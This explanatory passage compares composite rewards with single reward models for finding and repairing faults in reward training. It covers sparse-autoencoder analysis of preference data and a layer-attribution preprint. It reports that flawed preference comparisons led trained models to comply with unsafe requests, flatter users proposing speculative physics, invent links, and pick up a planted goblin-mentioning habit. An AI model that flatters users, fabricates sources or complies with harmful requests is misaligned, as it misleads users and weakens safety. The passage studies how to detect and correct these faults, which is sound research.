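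The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder over the prompts and answers and grouped features that tend to occur together. One analysis starts from a kind of answer, such as a refusal, and finds the parts of the dataset where the preference labels favour it or count against it. Another starts from a kind of prompt and calculates

$$\Delta=\bar u_{\text{match}}-\bar u_{\text{rest}}$$

where $u$ is how much more the preferred answer in a comparison shows a given group of features than the rejected one does. The first term is the average of $u$ over the comparisons whose prompts most strongly match that kind, and the second is its average over all the others. The subtraction removes differences found throughout the dataset. If preferred answers contain more refusals everywhere, for instance, $\Delta$ is large only where the excess is greater than usual. A language model then describes the groups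 so that people can look through the results.

After training, Bhalla and colleagues compared the predicted changes with the real ones. The analysis that starts from answers accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed. The one that starts from prompts accounted for 58%, probably because many of its groups cover only about 0.1% of the data.

The search found that some comparisons rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests than before. Other comparisons encouraged the model to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, or to add links when discussing sensitive topics. Almost all of those links were invented. The search didn't require anyone to suspect these faults in advance, whereas OpenAI compared its reward signals only after people had noticed the goblins.

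To correct a fault, the researchers can filter the data or change the reward to

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures the unwanted feature and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. This adds a named component to a reward that had none, so the repaired reward is a composite one.

In one test of these corrections, the researchers altered the training data for 5% of prompts to teach Llama to mention goblins, which then appeared in about half of its answers on a set of test prompts. Several corrections, including the penalty, greatly reduced the mentions. But the researchers already knew which trait to suppress, and identifying it had been the difficult part for OpenAI.

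Natural faults were harder to correct. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text or emoji, other kinds usually declined too. These repairs, like changes to composite rewards, can therefore affect more than their target. Penalties based on autoencoder features had fewer side effects, but they also removed less of the targeted formatting. For refusals of harmful requests, the penalty method gave the most consistent improvement across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Bhalla and colleagues also tried to correct four faults tied to particular prompts, but only the invented links showed a statistically significant decrease.

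### Which layers produce the score

Another approach is to ask which layers of a reward model are responsible for its score. The software library *reward-lens*, which a single author described in a preprint in April 2026, does this for models that compute their score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a final internal state. That state is itself a sum of contributions from the layers, so the score divides exactly:

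$$r=w^{\top}h_0+\sum_{j=1}^{64} w^{\top}c_j+b$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial state, $c_j$ is the contribution of one part of a layer, $w$ contains the final weights and $b$ is a constant. The attribution to part $j$ is $w^{\top}c_j$. Both tested models have 32 layers, each with two such parts.

An exact sum can still mislead about causes, because each part also affects the parts after it. The preprint checks this by replacing one part's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer and measuring how much the final score changes. If attribution identified the most important parts, it should rank them in roughly the same order as this test.

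It didn't do so for either model. The mean rank correlation was −0.256 for a single-score model from Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last layer had the largest attribution (5.60), but replacing the outputs of the late layers had almost no effect, while replacing part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31.

The evidence is thin because each model's mean comes from only three pairs of answers, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The preprint suggests that late layers have little effect because other paths through the network compensate for them. But only a normalisation step lies between the last layer's output and the score, so nothing after that layer could compensate. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how the two quantities were measured.

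Even if the finding holds up, it concerns internal layers, not ArmoRM's named heads. By default, the library represents the model by the average of all 19 heads instead of analysing each one. ArmoRM's total is the weighted sum of those heads' corrected scores, just as SARM's score is the weighted sum of its features. In both models, we can trust how much each part contributes to the total, but we still need to check whether its name is accurate.

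### How much of the advantage remains

With these tools, a single reward model is much easier to inspect than advocates of composite rewards often suggest. It is about as good as a composite reward for confirming a suspected fault, because anyone can score answers with and without a habit. Analysing the data may well reveal unsuspected faults better than looking at component scores does. Component scores divide the reward only into parts that the designers chose, and the goblins didn't match those parts.

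The composite reward keeps a clear advantage in the next step, finding the part responsible. Developers can record component scores during training with almost no extra effort, and in a weighted sum, the weighted scores add up exactly to the total reward. To get something similar from a single reward model, they have to train an autoencoder, have a language model describe its features, and test the descriptions. Even then, they get an incomplete list of features that correlate with people's choices. Developers can also usually identify where a component came from, such as a set of instructions or the team that wrote it, so they know whom to ask and what to switch off.

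How much this helps depends on the component. If the fault is in a program check, developers can read the code to see why it happened. If it is in a learned scorer, they have traced it to a smaller single reward model, and they need the same interpretability tools to go further. The Nerdy reward may be an example, since OpenAI identified it as the source but doesn't explain why it favoured creatures. Composite rewards and interpretability tools work well together because developers can use the component scores to narrow the search, then use the tools to examine the component at fault.

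A composite reward has a smaller advantage when it comes to repairing faults. Developers can delete a component in minutes, while correcting comparisons and retraining a reward model takes longer. However, they can edit a SARM feature's weight as quickly as a component's. With either kind of reward, they still have to retrain the policy and remove its old answers from later training data. In the goblin case, most of the delay came before OpenAI compared its reward signals, when the habit still seemed harmless, and a better-organised reward wouldn't have shortened that period.

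None of the studies behind these judgments compares the two designs on the same fault. A fair test would plant identical faults in a composite reward and a single reward model, give investigators the best tools for each, and measure how long they take to find the cause.
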